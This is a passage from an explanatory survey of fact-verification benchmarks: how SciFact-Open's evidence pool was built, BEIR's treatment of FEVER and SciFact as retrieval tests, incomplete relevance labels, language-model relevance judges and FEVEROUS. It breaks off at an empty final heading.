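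SciFact-Open draws its corpus from the articles on medicine or biology in a 2019 release of S2ORC that cite at least one other article and have been cited at least once. About 6.5 million articles meet these criteria, and the corpus is a random sample of 500,000, including SciFact's original abstracts. SciFact-Open sets no standard for the journal, so its corpus also has the obscure papers that SciFact mostly lacks. It limits the sample to 500,000 because a larger one would have held more evidence than annotators could hope to find.

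### Forming the pool

The 279 claims and 500,000 abstracts make about 140 million pairs. Wadden and colleagues used pooling to choose which of these people should read:

1. A search based on BM25, followed by a neural model that reordered the results, picked 50 abstracts for each claim, or 13,950 pairs in all.
2. Four systems each gave every pair a probability for Supported, Refuted and NEI. The larger of the first two served as the system's confidence that the abstract contained evidence.
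3. Each system's pairs went into a single ranking across all claims, and the 250 with the highest confidence entered the pool.
4. The four lists overlapped, so the pool had 732 different pairs instead of 1,000.
5. Three professional annotators with degrees in fields related to biology judged the pairs. If the first annotator saw clearly that an abstract had no evidence, the label was NEI and nobody checked it. Otherwise a second annotator checked the label, and the two discussed any disagreement.

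The scoring treats every pair outside the pool and the original SciFact evidence as NEI.

A small invented example shows what this procedure can miss. Two systems score five pairs, and each contributes its top three.

| Pair | System A's confidence | System B's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, abstract a | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Claim 1, abstract b | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Claim 2, abstract c | 0.80 | 0.20 |
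| Claim 2, abstract d | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Claim 3, abstract e | 0.75 | 0.70 |

System A contributes abstracts a, b and c, and system B contributes a, d and b. The pool therefore has four claim-abstract pairs, and nobody reads abstract e, although both systems rated it as probably containing evidence. If e does refute claim 3, a later system that correctly returns it will lose precision because the answer will be counted as an error.

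Claim 3 gets no new judgments because all the claims share one ranking. Search competitions that use pooling usually judge a fixed number of documents for each query, often around 50. Wadden and colleagues chose a single ranking to find as much evidence as possible in the annotators' time, so they checked some claims far more thoroughly than others.

### The evidence that annotators found

Annotators found evidence in 251 of the 732 pairs (34%). The total is 460 evidence pairs, including 209 from SciFact. Pairs selected by two or more systems contained evidence more often (48%) than pairs selected by only one (29%).

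To estimate how much the procedure misses, Wadden and colleagues applied it to SciFact's original evidence. The search placed 187 of the 209 abstracts in its top 50, and 171 (82%) would have reached the annotators. The procedure probably finds a smaller share of new evidence, because the systems had been developed on SciFact and agreed much more on its abstracts. When two systems were compared, the evidence pairs that both returned made up at least 50% of those that either returned on SciFact's abstracts, but at most 20% on the added ones.

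Half of all the evidence belongs to 34 claims, or 12% of the total, and 14 claims account for half of the new evidence. Annotators found 19 new evidence abstracts for "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors" but none for a claim about inhibiting the protein HDAC6 in mice with a particular kind of tumour. Claims with at least four new abstracts are shorter than claims with none and mention better-known entities. A PubMed search for an entity in one of these claims returns a median of 198,000 articles, compared with 49,000 for claims with no new evidence. The few heavily studied claims therefore have a large effect on a system's F1.

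### Narrow studies and broad claims

Annotators often found abstracts that were relevant to a claim but did not quite match its scope. For example, one claim is "Teaching hospitals provide better care than non-teaching hospitals", and an abstract reports that women with gynaecological cancers may live longer if they are treated at teaching or regional cancer centres. This is good evidence about cancer care, but the claim is about care in general.

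Wadden and colleagues had annotators compare the scope of the claim and the abstract in 206 of the pairs, and the scopes differed in 91 (44%). The abstract was narrower than the claim in 53 and broader in 18. In the other 20, it covered something closely related, such as a different imaging technique. Mismatches were more common for less-studied claims (58%) than for well-studied ones (35%), partly because less-studied claims tend to be very specific and the available abstracts are broader.

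Annotators still had to choose a label, and followed four rules that Wadden and colleagues attribute to FEVER:

| What the abstract does | Label |
|---|---|
| Supports a narrower version of the claim | Supported |
| Refutes a narrower version | NEI |
| Supports a broader version | NEI |
| Refutes a broader version | Refuted |

The rules are consistent if a broad claim means "in at least some cases". On that reading, better cancer care is enough to support the claim about teaching hospitals, and a study that found no benefit for cancer patients would neither support nor refute it. But few readers would take the claim that way. The rules also favour broad claims, because a narrow study can support them but never refute them.

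Another abstract, labelled Refuted for the same claim, reports that a hospital's teaching status on its own doesn't markedly improve or worsen patients' outcomes overall. This refutes the claim only if the claim is about hospitals in general. Both abstracts could be right, and the conflict comes from reading the claim in two ways.

Of the 81 claims with at least two evidence abstracts, 16 (20%) have one that supports the claim and another that refutes it. SciFact has no such claims. Wadden and colleagues found that a mismatch of scope often caused the conflict, though the abstracts can also measure different things. For the claim that bariatric surgery harms mental health, one abstract reports more self-harm and more use of psychiatric services after the operation, while another reports fewer depressive symptoms and higher self-esteem.

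One remedy is for a system to return a corrected claim with each abstract, such as "Teaching hospitals provide better gynecological cancer care". Annotators wrote corrections for the 91 mismatched pairs, which Wadden and colleagues released for research. Wadden (2023) proposes in *Knowledge-Intensive NLP for Real-World Information Needs* that a system also help users narrow the claim themselves. For example, a claim that alcohol raises cancer risk doesn't specify the kind of drink, the kind of cancer or the population. Wadden expects evaluation to be the hard part, since people may disagree about which details matter.

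### Scores on the larger corpus

Wadden and colleagues tested the four systems that had supplied the pool and a fifth, ARSJoint, which came out after the annotation. Two of the four were versions of MultiVerS that differed in their training. The scores are abstract-level F1 for the label only. The second column shows the negative sampling ratio, which is the number of irrelevant abstracts per relevant one in each system's training.

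| System | Negative sampling ratio | F1, SciFact | F1, SciFact-Open | Precision, SciFact-Open | Recall, SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 68.2 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 67.2 |
| ParagraphJoint | 10 | 69.1 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| MultiVerS (ratio 10) | 10 | 67.6 | 51.3 | 49.6 | 53.0 |
| MultiVerS (ratio 20) | 20 | 72.5 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 40.7 |
| ARSJoint | 12 | 71.2 | 41.4 | 46.1 | 37.6 |

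Every system's F1 fell by at least 16 points, and VerT5erini's fell by nearly 32. The ranking also changed, but the three systems with an F1 above 50 are within one standard deviation of one another.

The standard MultiVerS, with a negative-sampling ratio of 20, was as precise as on SciFact, but its recall fell from 71.2 to 40.7. VerT5erini's recall fell only from 73.0 to 67.2, but its precision dropped from 64.0 to 25.0. Negative sampling probably explains most of this difference. A system trained on few irrelevant abstracts tends to accept too many of them, which matters little when the corpus has few abstracts on each subject. But a search of 500,000 abstracts can fill its top 50 results with ones that are on the subject but don't settle the claim. A system trained on many irrelevant abstracts accepts fewer of these but also rejects more real evidence.

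The two versions of MultiVerS have the same architecture, yet the one with a ratio of 10 behaved more like ParagraphJoint than like the other version. The ratio therefore affected precision and recall more than the system's design did. A high ratio also slows training, since a ratio of 20 adds 20 other pairs for each relevant one.

The best setting depends on how well studied the claims are. The standard MultiVerS had an F1 of 64.8 on less-studied claims but only 34.7 on well-studied ones, for which it found less than a quarter of the evidence. VerT5erini did better on well-studied claims than on less-studied ones, with F1 scores of 42.7 and 32.1. The systems rarely confused Supported with Refuted, and nearly all their errors were about whether an abstract contained evidence.

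VerT5erini's measured precision is probably too low, though, because annotators judged only some of the abstracts it returned. Its recall and precision imply that it returned about 1,240 abstracts as evidence, roughly five times the 250 pairs it contributed to the pool. Many of the rest had no human judgment and counted as wrong. The same calculation gives about 250 for the standard MultiVerS, so annotators had judged nearly everything it returned. VerT5erini's F1 rose from about 30 to 36.4 as annotators went from 100 pairs per system to 250, and would probably have risen further with more annotation.

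### How reliable the pool is

Wadden and colleagues checked whether a deeper pool would have changed the results. The first 50 pairs from each system yielded 83 new pieces of evidence, while increasing the depth from 200 to 250 pairs per system yielded 24. Increasing it from 225 to 250 changed each system's F1 by less than 2%. They concluded that annotators had found most of the evidence in the corpus.

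That conclusion goes a little beyond the test. The last 24 finds are almost a tenth of the 251, so there was still evidence left to find. The test also shows only what these four systems would have added if people had read more of their results. All four judged abstracts from the same search, so an abstract outside its top 50 could not enter the pool, however many results people read. Most of the confirmed evidence ranked in the top 20, which suggests that 50 was enough for this search, but a different kind of search might find abstracts that this one missed. Wadden and colleagues tried one that compares texts by meaning instead of shared words, but rejected it because it worked poorly.

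The small number of systems was a bigger weakness. Adding the fourth system to the pool still changed F1 by about 10% for VerT5erini and MultiVerS, averaged over all possible orders of adding the systems. Search competitions usually pool many more than four systems, but only four suitable ones had published code and trained models when annotation began in the summer of 2021.

They then scored each system again without the evidence that only its own predictions had brought into the pool.

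| System | F1, own predictions in the pool | F1, own predictions left out | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVerS (ratio 20) | 52.4 | 51.6 | 0.8 |
| MultiVerS (ratio 10) | 51.3 | 43.7 | 7.6 |
| ParagraphJoint | 50.3 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| VerT5erini | 36.4 | 30.5 | 5.9 |

Three of the systems lost about 15% of their F1. The standard MultiVerS lost almost none because it had found little evidence that the other systems missed. Wadden and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to SciFact's abstracts.

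A new system has no predictions in the pool, so it should be compared with the "excluded" scores in the third column. ARSJoint, which was also not in the pool, scores 41.4. That is about one point below ParagraphJoint's excluded score of 42.3, but nine points below its usual score of 50.3. A new system with an F1 of 47 would beat three of the four pooled systems on their excluded scores, yet it would look like a failure against their usual scores.

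The comparison is inexact even with the excluded scores. A pooled system's excluded score uses evidence from the three other systems, while a new system is scored against evidence from all four, which slightly favours the new system. But a new system that works very differently will find more abstracts that nobody has judged. The more evidence it finds that the 2021 systems missed, the more precision it loses. Having people judge those abstracts would settle the comparison.

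### Labels without sentences

SciFact-Open has no rationales for its new evidence. Marking sentences was too expensive, so annotators recorded only a label for each abstract, and systems don't have to return sentences. SciFact-Open therefore can't test whether a system found the sentences that justify its label, which was central to FEVER and SciFact. The FEVER-trained VeriSci often labelled abstracts correctly without finding those sentences, and this failure wouldn't show up in SciFact-Open scores.

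### Later uses of the claims

Wadden and colleagues said they might add predictions from newer systems to the pool, but their repository, which contains the annotations and every system's predictions, describes only the original round of judgments. Later researchers have mostly used the dataset unchanged, as in *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024), or kept the claims and changed the task.

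Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, checked 693 SciFact claims, leaving out NEI claims, against 20.6 million PubMed abstracts and scored only the final verdict. F1 was 82.8 with the annotated evidence and 76.8 with the better of two searches, a much smaller loss than on SciFact-Open. But a verdict needs only one good abstract, and without NEI claims the systems don't have to decide whether there is any evidence, which was their main difficulty on SciFact-Open. Two thirds of the claims are Supported, so if F1 refers to that label, as the description suggests, a program that always answers Supported would get 79.4, which is higher than the better search's score.

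*OpenScholar* (2024) uses SciFact in a similar way, with 40 million passages and no NEI claims, and *SciRAG* (2025) follows its setup. *SMART* (Vallurupalli and Ferraro, 2026) takes claims from SciFact-Open but keeps only those with a single representative label. These tests need one right answer for each claim, and there isn't one in the literature for the claim about teaching hospitals.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, checked SciFact-Open's claims against 30.3 million medical passages, using GPT-5.4 as the verifier. They report an F1 of 72.5 for detecting refuted claims. MultiVerS has the same F1 on SciFact, but the two scores are not comparable because they measure different things. Their corpus held about 81% of SciFact-Open's evidence. In a separate analysis of claims from medical answers, even their best search had trouble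 finding passages about the right condition or population, which is the same problem of scope.

None of these projects had people judge new pairs of claims and abstracts. *SciClaimHunt* criticises SciFact-Open and earlier datasets for being small and relying on abstracts, but it offers a new set of generated claims instead of a larger pool. SciFact-Open's recorded evidence still consists of what SciFact's annotators marked and what four systems from 2021 ranked highly.

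## FEVER and SciFact as document-retrieval tests

Many researchers now use FEVER and SciFact to test search without verification. The claim becomes a search query, and the system ranks Wikipedia pages or abstracts by how well they match it. Most of this work uses the information-retrieval benchmark *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), which puts 18 existing datasets into one format to test how well search models work on material unlike their training data. Three of the datasets, FEVER, SciFact and Climate-FEVER, are for fact-checking. Climate-FEVER pairs real-world claims about the climate with FEVER's Wikipedia pages.

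### Claims as queries

| | FEVER in BEIR | SciFact in BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 6,666 | 300 |
| Documents to search | 5,416,568 | 5,183 |
| Relevant documents, all queries | 7,937 | 339 |
| Average query length (words) | 8.1 | 12.4 |
| Average document length (words) | 84.8 | 213.6 |

The totals of relevant documents come from *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), which set up the benchmark's official leaderboard. The FEVER queries come from the original test set of 9,999 claims. That set has exactly 6,666 Supported and Refuted claims, so BEIR must have dropped the NEI claims, which have no evidence page for a search to find. The SciFact queries are the 300 claims in the development fold, whose labels are public.

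BEIR scores rankings by nDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. A relevant document earns a full point at the top of the list and less further down:

DCG@10 = sum of relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / the highest DCG@10 that any ranking could reach

For FEVER and SciFact, relᵢ is 1 if the document at rank i is listed as relevant to the query and 0 otherwise. A system's score on a dataset is the average of its scores on the individual queries. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues chose this measure because precision and recall ignore the order of the results, and because it also works for datasets that grade relevance on a scale.

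Suppose the claim about the Rodney King riots is a query, and its two evidence pages (on the riots and on Los Angeles County) are the relevant documents. A system ranks the riots page first and the county page fourth:

DCG@10 = 1/log₂(2) + 1/log₂(5) = 1 + 0.43 = 1.43

best possible = 1/log₂(2) + 1/log₂(3) = 1 + 0.63 = 1.63

nDCG@10 = 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88

If the county page missed the top ten, the system would still score 1/1.63, or 0.61, on BEIR, but its FEVER score would be zero because one page can't supply the complete evidence. The reverse can also happen, because some claims have two evidence sets on different pages. A system that finds only one set can earn the full point on FEVER but gets at most 0.61 on BEIR, which lists the relevant pages without recording which ones belong together.

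### Relevance in SciFact means "cited"

For each claim, SciFact lists the abstracts that the source sentence cited and the abstracts in which annotators found evidence. The dataset's loading program on Hugging Face stores the two lists in separate fields. Wadden and colleagues report that every claim has at least one cited abstract, but 516 of the 1,409 claims have no evidence abstract. In the development fold, 112 of the 300 claims have none. If BEIR counted only evidence abstracts as relevant, those 112 queries would have no relevant abstract.

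In BEIR's version of SciFact, each of the 300 test queries has at least one relevant abstract. MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), a larger collection of tests that includes SciFact, distributes the relevance file on Hugging Face. The file lists 339 relevant abstracts, nearly matching the 340 claim-abstract pairs in the development set of *scifact_entailment*, another version of SciFact on Hugging Face. BEIR therefore counts an abstract as relevant to a SciFact claim if the claim's source cited it, whether or not the abstract contains evidence.

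Two of the 112 claims are "0-dimensional biomaterials show inductive properties" and "Aspirin inhibits the production of PGE2". For the first, a copy of the development file in the code change *Add Chroma to Vector Database examples* lists one cited abstract and no evidence. On the aspirin query, a system gets full marks for ranking the cited abstract first, although that abstract doesn't settle the claim. If another abstract in the corpus reported the effect, ranking that one first would lower the score.

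For 37% of its queries, BEIR's version of SciFact is therefore closer to SCIDOCS, another task in the collection, in which the query is a paper's title and the correct results are papers it cites. A model that finds text on the same subject should do well on these queries, but one that ranks abstracts by whether they settle the claim could rank the cited abstract lower and do worse. BEIR's average combines these queries with the 188 whose claims have evidence, so it doesn't show which kind of query a model handles well.

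### What a ranking leaves out

BEIR scores systems on how highly they rank the right page introduction or abstract, and does not require them to select sentences. It therefore covers only the first of the three stages in most verification systems.

BEIR also does not record labels. A claim and its reversal have the same relevant abstract. For example, one SciFact claim links the protein ALDH1 to poorer outcomes in breast cancer and another links it to better outcomes, and both are matched to the same abstract. Because some abstracts are relevant to more than one claim, the 339 relevant abstracts include only 283 different documents. An embedding model represents a text as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. If it gives the two ALDH1 claims almost the same numbers, it can find the abstract equally well for both, but it would be hard to choose the right label for each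 claim from those numbers.

Averaging also hides any difference in results between true and false claims, although false claims tend to make poorer queries. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) notes that few studies report results for the two separately. Half of BEIR's FEVER queries are Refuted claims, so good results on the other half could mask a search method's poor performance on them.

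A ranking always has a first result, so a retrieval system never has to decide that the corpus holds no evidence for a claim. In the verification task that Wadden and colleagues define, a system must instead select the abstracts that contain evidence, and all others count as NEI.

KILT, the collection that moved FEVER to a newer Wikipedia snapshot, keeps more of the original task. Each claim still has its label, and a system can return an answer with the passages that justify it. Hugging Face's *kilt_tasks* has fields for the original FEVER page and sentence numbers, and for a BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. According to a copy of KILT's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, this score compares the new passage with the original evidence, so researchers can see how much the text has changed since 2017. The training file has 104,966 claims, about 4% fewer than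 FEVER's 109,810 Supported and Refuted training claims. KILT has no NEI claims either, so it doesn't test whether a system can recognise missing evidence.

### Documents outside the judged set

Thakur, Reimers and colleagues compared ten search methods and found that BM25, a word-matching method, was hard to beat on unfamiliar data. It scored 0.753 on FEVER, where two of the other nine methods beat it, and 0.665 on SciFact, where three did. On Climate-FEVER, with nearly the same pages to search, it scored only 0.213. FEVER's annotators had to name the subject of the source page in each claim, so a claim usually contains the title of the page to be found. The climate claims come from outside Wikipedia and lack this clue, though they are also longer and have three relevant pages on average.

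Some of BM25's advantage in such tests may come from how people chose the documents to judge. If they judged only what word-matching systems found, a relevant document that shares few words with the query has no judgment and counts as irrelevant. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues measured this effect on TREC-COVID, a search competition on COVID-19 research. Its dataset has unusually thorough judgments, 66,336 for 50 queries, which came from pooling the results of many competing systems. They counted the unjudged documents in each method's top ten results, judged the 980 missing query-document pairs themselves without knowing which system had returned them, and rescored every method.

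| Method | How it searches | Unjudged in top ten | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| docT5query | Matches words, after adding likely queries to each document | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| BM25 + CE | BM25, then a neural model reorders the results | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| ColBERT | Compares embeddings word by word | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
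| ANCE | Compares embeddings of whole texts | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | Compares embeddings of whole texts | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| DPR | Compares embeddings of whole texts | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |

Word-matching methods gained almost nothing from the new judgments because the pool already contained most of the documents they retrieved. ANCE gained eight points and went from just below BM25 to well above it, so the original scores had ranked the two in the wrong order on this dataset.

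FEVER and SciFact can also penalise unusual systems, but the size of the effect on TREC-COVID doesn't apply to them. TREC-COVID has almost 500 relevant documents per query, so a pool can miss many of them, whereas a FEVER claim about an actor's birthplace may have only one or two useful pages. Both tests still favour systems that retrieve the obvious source, because FEVER's annotators started from the page about the claim's subject and SciFact's read only cited abstracts.

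### How often a negative is really relevant

Missing judgments also affect training. Researchers train a search model on queries, relevant passages and "hard negatives", which are passages that a search ranks highly but nobody has marked as relevant. If a hard negative is in fact relevant, the model learns to rank a relevant passage too low.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to look for such errors in seven training sets, including FEVER. GPT-4o mini checked every hard negative, and the more expensive GPT-4o then checked the cases it flagged. Of the 29,096 FEVER training examples, with 20 hard negatives each, GPT-4o mini flagged 7,764. GPT-4o also flagged 3,577 of these, or 12.3% of all the examples. The rate was about a third for Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and under 3% for SCIDOCSRR, a set of scientific papers.

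The 12.3% is only a rough estimate. When three people judged 670 of the disputed passages, GPT-4o's labels had a kappa of 0.39 with theirs, and the cheaper model's had 0.32. The check's standard for relevance is also looser than FEVER's standard for evidence. For the claim that Charles, Prince of Wales is patron of numerous other organisations, the models picked out a page about the former head of one of his charities, which is related to the claim but does not support it.

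Thakur, Zhang and colleagues then trained models on three versions of the data: with the affected examples removed, with only the false negatives removed, and with the false negatives relabelled as relevant. Relabelling worked best overall. For a model called E5, it raised average nDCG@10 from 0.425 to 0.445 on the seven BEIR datasets that the model had not trained on. E5's score fell from 0.878 to 0.871 on FEVER and rose from 0.735 to 0.740 on SciFact. Differences that small may be noise, but relabelling would be expected to help little on FEVER because BEIR's relevance labels for the test claims stayed the same. A model that learned to return more of the relevant pages got no credit for those that FEVER's annotators had missed.

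Better search makes incomplete labels more of a problem. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, studied this in conversational question answering, where a system should decline to answer if its documents don't contain the answer. An easy shortcut for benchmark designers is to assume the answer is missing whenever none of the retrieved documents is labeled relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov tested this shortcut on 858 questions with five documents each, using a language model, phi-4, to judge whether the documents contained the answer.

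| Search method | nDCG@10 | Searches that found no listed document | Of those, share that still contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, current question only | 0.18 | 72% | 28% |
| BM25 with the conversation so far | 0.44 | 35% | 45% |
| BM25 with queries expanded by a language model | 0.55 | 23% | 68% |
| The same, plus embeddings | 0.59 | 18% | 72% |

When the weakest search returned no listed document, it had usually missed the answer, whereas the best search's results usually still contained the answer in text the labels didn't cover. Part of this trend is expected because a strong search has few real failures, so labelling errors make up a larger share of its apparent failures.

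A lenient judge could have produced the same pattern, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked the finding in several ways. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 250 of the results without seeing the labels or the search method, and the decline remained. The researchers also counted results that contained a near-copy of a listed document, a check that requires no judge. These made up 1.6% of the apparent failures for the weakest search and 16.4% for the third method. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly from the supposedly useless documents, compared with 1% without documents.

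The problem was smaller but still present on MTRAG, whose relevance labels come from people. The share of apparent failures that contained the answer rose from 23% for the weakest search to about 40% for the stronger ones. MTRAG's annotators call a question unanswerable when they find no relevant passage, and FEVER's annotators assigned NEI the same way. If the pattern holds for FEVER, a system with better search will more often find real evidence for a claim labelled NEI and lose a point for using it. BEIR avoids this error by leaving out NEI claims.

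### Language models as judges of relevance

Having people judge every new result is expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to do it. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models with professional judges on 4,222 passages. The best, GPT-4o, agreed with the professionals about as well as human judges had agreed with one another in earlier studies. LLaMA 3 70B, an open model, labelled the whole set for $2.63 and agreed with the professionals about as closely as GPT-4, which cost $29.49.

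Researchers often only need to know which of two systems is better, and the labels don't all have to be right for that. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of labels that eight teams had produced with language models for the same search competition. Many of the sets produced similar rankings of the competing systems, but the scores themselves differed. A score based on one model's labels is therefore hard to compare with a score based on another's, even if both sets of labels put the same system first.

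The models also tend to label too many passages relevant. The professionals in Alaofi and colleagues' study marked 33% of the passages as relevant, while Claude 3 Opus marked between 50% and 71%, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o was closer, at 32% to 41%. For the five strongest models, a label of "not relevant" was right at least 82% of the time, but a label of "relevant" was right only 39% to 69% of the time. Passages wrongly labelled relevant tended to contain more of the query's words. When Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words into random passages, many of the models labelled the nonsense relevant.

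This weakness matters for FEVER and SciFact because their hard cases are passages that mention everything in the claim without showing whether it is true. A judge that accepts such a passage would wrongly add it to the answer key as evidence. Relabelling hard negatives also depends on "relevant" labels, which are the less reliable kind. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues reduced the risk by having GPT-4o confirm each case, but nobody has done a similar check with FEVER's stricter standard of evidence.

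Rahmani and colleagues also warn of circularity, in which a language model that both ranks and judges the documents may reward its own mistakes. They describe an experiment in which researchers tried to game an automatic judge by building a set of search results that followed its own procedure. The results consistently scored higher with the automatic judge than with people. A safer use is to have a model find the doubtful cases and let people decide them, though people still have to read them.

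### Models that have already trained on the test

BEIR was meant to test models on unfamiliar data, but many models have now trained on FEVER. It is part of the BGE collection, 1.6 million examples that researchers use to train embedding models. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues write that well-known models such as E5-Mistral, GRIT-LM and NV-Embed trained on many of the datasets in this collection. In their own experiments, they exclude FEVER from the BEIR datasets they count as unseen by their models.

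The table shows how scores have changed. The last two systems trained on a set of examples that included FEVER's.

| System | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.753 | 0.665 |
| BM25 + CE (2021) | 0.819 | 0.688 |
| Contriever, an embedding model (2023 results) | 0.758 | 0.677 |
| E5, an embedding model (2025) | 0.878 | 0.735 |
| E5, then a Qwen2.5 model reorders the results (2025) | 0.941 | 0.786 |

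E5 beats Contriever by 12 points on FEVER and by 6 on SciFact. Some of the extra gain on FEVER probably comes from E5's training on FEVER claims, though the two models differ in other ways and these results don't separate the causes. The training did not directly reveal the test answers, since FEVER's training and test claims come from different pages. A model trained on FEVER mostly learns the style of the claims and what kind of page answers them, so its FEVER score is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new kind of query.

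There is less evidence that models were trained on SciFact than on FEVER. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues leave SciFact out of their list of unseen datasets, but it isn't one of the seven training sets they used. If a developer trained on it, this would compromise the test more than training on FEVER would. The training claim "0-dimensional biomaterials lack inductive properties" and the test claim that they show such properties have the same relevant abstract, so a model could learn the answer to the test query from the training fold.

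BEIR's design doesn't prevent either kind of training. Its software scores a system on the researcher's own computer, so the answers have to be public. SciFact has a separate set of test claims whose labels AI2 keeps secret, but BEIR doesn't use them. Some researchers have responded by generating new tests. AIR-Bench, which Thakur, Zhang and colleagues used alongside BEIR, has language models write the queries and labels in fields such as law, finance and healthcare, so its questions aren't copies of the usual training data. E5 averaged 0.368 on AIR-Bench, and 0.386 after training on the relabelled data. But no person checks AIR-Bench's labels when it is built, so the leniency that Alaofi and colleagues found in language-model judges could affect its scores as well.

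## Later benchmarks, and how current systems score

Many later benchmarks were designed to fix faults in FEVER and SciFact. VitaminC tests whether a system changes its verdict when the evidence changes, and HoVer requires it to combine evidence from several pages. *FEVEROUS* added tables and annotated evidence for NEI claims. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. For *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), scientists wrote claims that appear in no publication. These last three datasets are smaller than FEVER and cost more per claim to build.

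| Benchmark | Claims | Who wrote the claims | Evidence | Agreement on labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 185,445 | Annotators, from Wikipedia sentences | Sentences from page introductions | 0.68 |
| FEVEROUS | 87,026 | Annotators, from Wikipedia passages and tables | Sentences and table cells from whole pages | 0.65 |
| AVeriTeC | 4,568 | Public figures, media and others | Questions with answers from the web | 0.62 |
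| SFBench | 197 | Materials scientists | An expert's explanation | 0.74, after revision |

### Tables, and evidence for every label

In FEVEROUS, a system searches whole Wikipedia pages, including tables, infoboxes and lists. The collection contains 95.6 million sentences and 11.8 million tables. Claims average 25.3 tokens, compared with 9.4 in FEVER. One claim is that Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay of *Red Sundown* from a story by Lewis B. Patten, who often published under three other names. Verifying it requires two cells from the infobox on the film's page and a sentence from Patten's page.

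For *FEVEROUS*, an annotator saw either four consecutive sentences or a table and wrote three claims. The first used only that material, the second had to add information from elsewhere, and the third altered one of the other two, much like FEVER's mutations. *FEVEROUS* set in advance whether the first claim should be true or false, because annotators mostly write true claims when they can choose.

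For each "not enough information" (NEI) claim in FEVEROUS, the annotator had to mark the most relevant information on Wikipedia, even though it did not settle the claim, so researchers no longer need to invent stand-in evidence. But only 4,242 claims (5%) are NEI, which gives a classifier few examples to learn from. Given the annotators' evidence, the team's baseline classifier had an F1 of 0.09 on NEI claims, against about 0.9 on the other two labels. After the team made extra NEI examples by deleting a sentence or a table from complete evidence, the F1 on NEI claims rose to 0.34.

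FEVEROUS also changed the rule for refuting a claim. Under FEVER's guidelines, if the evidence describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" is labeled NEI. FEVEROUS annotators asked whether the claim would have misled them, given the evidence. This one would have, so it is labeled Refuted. The new rule is closer to how people ordinarily read, but the label now depends partly on what an annotator expects Wikipedia to mention.

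During annotation, the FEVEROUS team checked for words that predicted the label and found no strong link between any word and a verdict. They later trained BERT on the claims alone, and it was right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label. The corresponding figures for FEVER are about 62% and 33%. This comparison makes FEVEROUS look somewhat better than it should, because FEVER's figures come from a set with equal numbers of each label. On an unbalanced set, a model can learn a few cues for the rarer labels and still gain little accuracy. Even so, cues as strong as FEVER's "refused to" would probably have produced a gain of more than two points.

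This care required 57 people to write claims and 54 to check them, hired after the team rejected 60% of candidates for writing and 46% for checking. Pairs of annotators who checked the same claim chose identical evidence only 42% of the time, which matters because a system earns a point only if it returns a complete annotated group of evidence. The baseline system returned a complete group and the right label for 18% of test claims. A version that used only sentences scored 12%, and one that used only tables scored 5%.

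The FEVEROUS paper acknowledges that its claims are still much simpler than real-world ones. The dataset has no claims that mislead by selecting facts that are true in isolation and leaving out the rest, which is a common tactic.

### Misinformation that nobody has refuted yet

Glockner and colleagues (2022) made a more basic objection in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. False stories tend to spread when reliable information is scarce, so there may be no published text that contradicts a rumour when it most needs checking. A FEVER claim labelled Refuted always comes with such a text, because the annotator had to find one.

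Glockner and colleagues compared the tasks researchers had defined with the way professional fact-checkers work, and concluded that, for most claims, those tasks do not let a system refute misinformation as fact-checkers do. For example, if a rumour about a new vaccine appears on the day the vaccine launches, a system built for FEVER would find nothing that contradicts it and answer NEI. A journalist could still trace the rumour to its source and show that the source doesn't support it.

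"Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation" (Glockner et al., 2022) sets two requirements for the evidence in a realistic dataset: it must be sufficient to refute the claim, and it must not come from an article that has already fact-checked the claim. None of the datasets surveyed in the paper met both. Its experiments also showed that models trained on one large dataset relied on text leaked from fact-checking articles. Such a model can score well on old claims but lack the evidence it relies on when a new claim appears.

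A defender of FEVER could reply that a controlled corpus is useful because it is artificial. Researchers know that the corpus contains the evidence, so they can replace one stage of a system with the human annotations and measure how much that stage contributes. If the evidence may not exist, a wrong answer could come from poor search, poor reading or an impossible task. FEVER's labels also describe only how a claim relates to Wikipedia. These points support using FEVER to measure search and reading, but they are no reason to expect that a system with a high FEVER score could stop a new rumour.

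### Claims that fact-checkers examined

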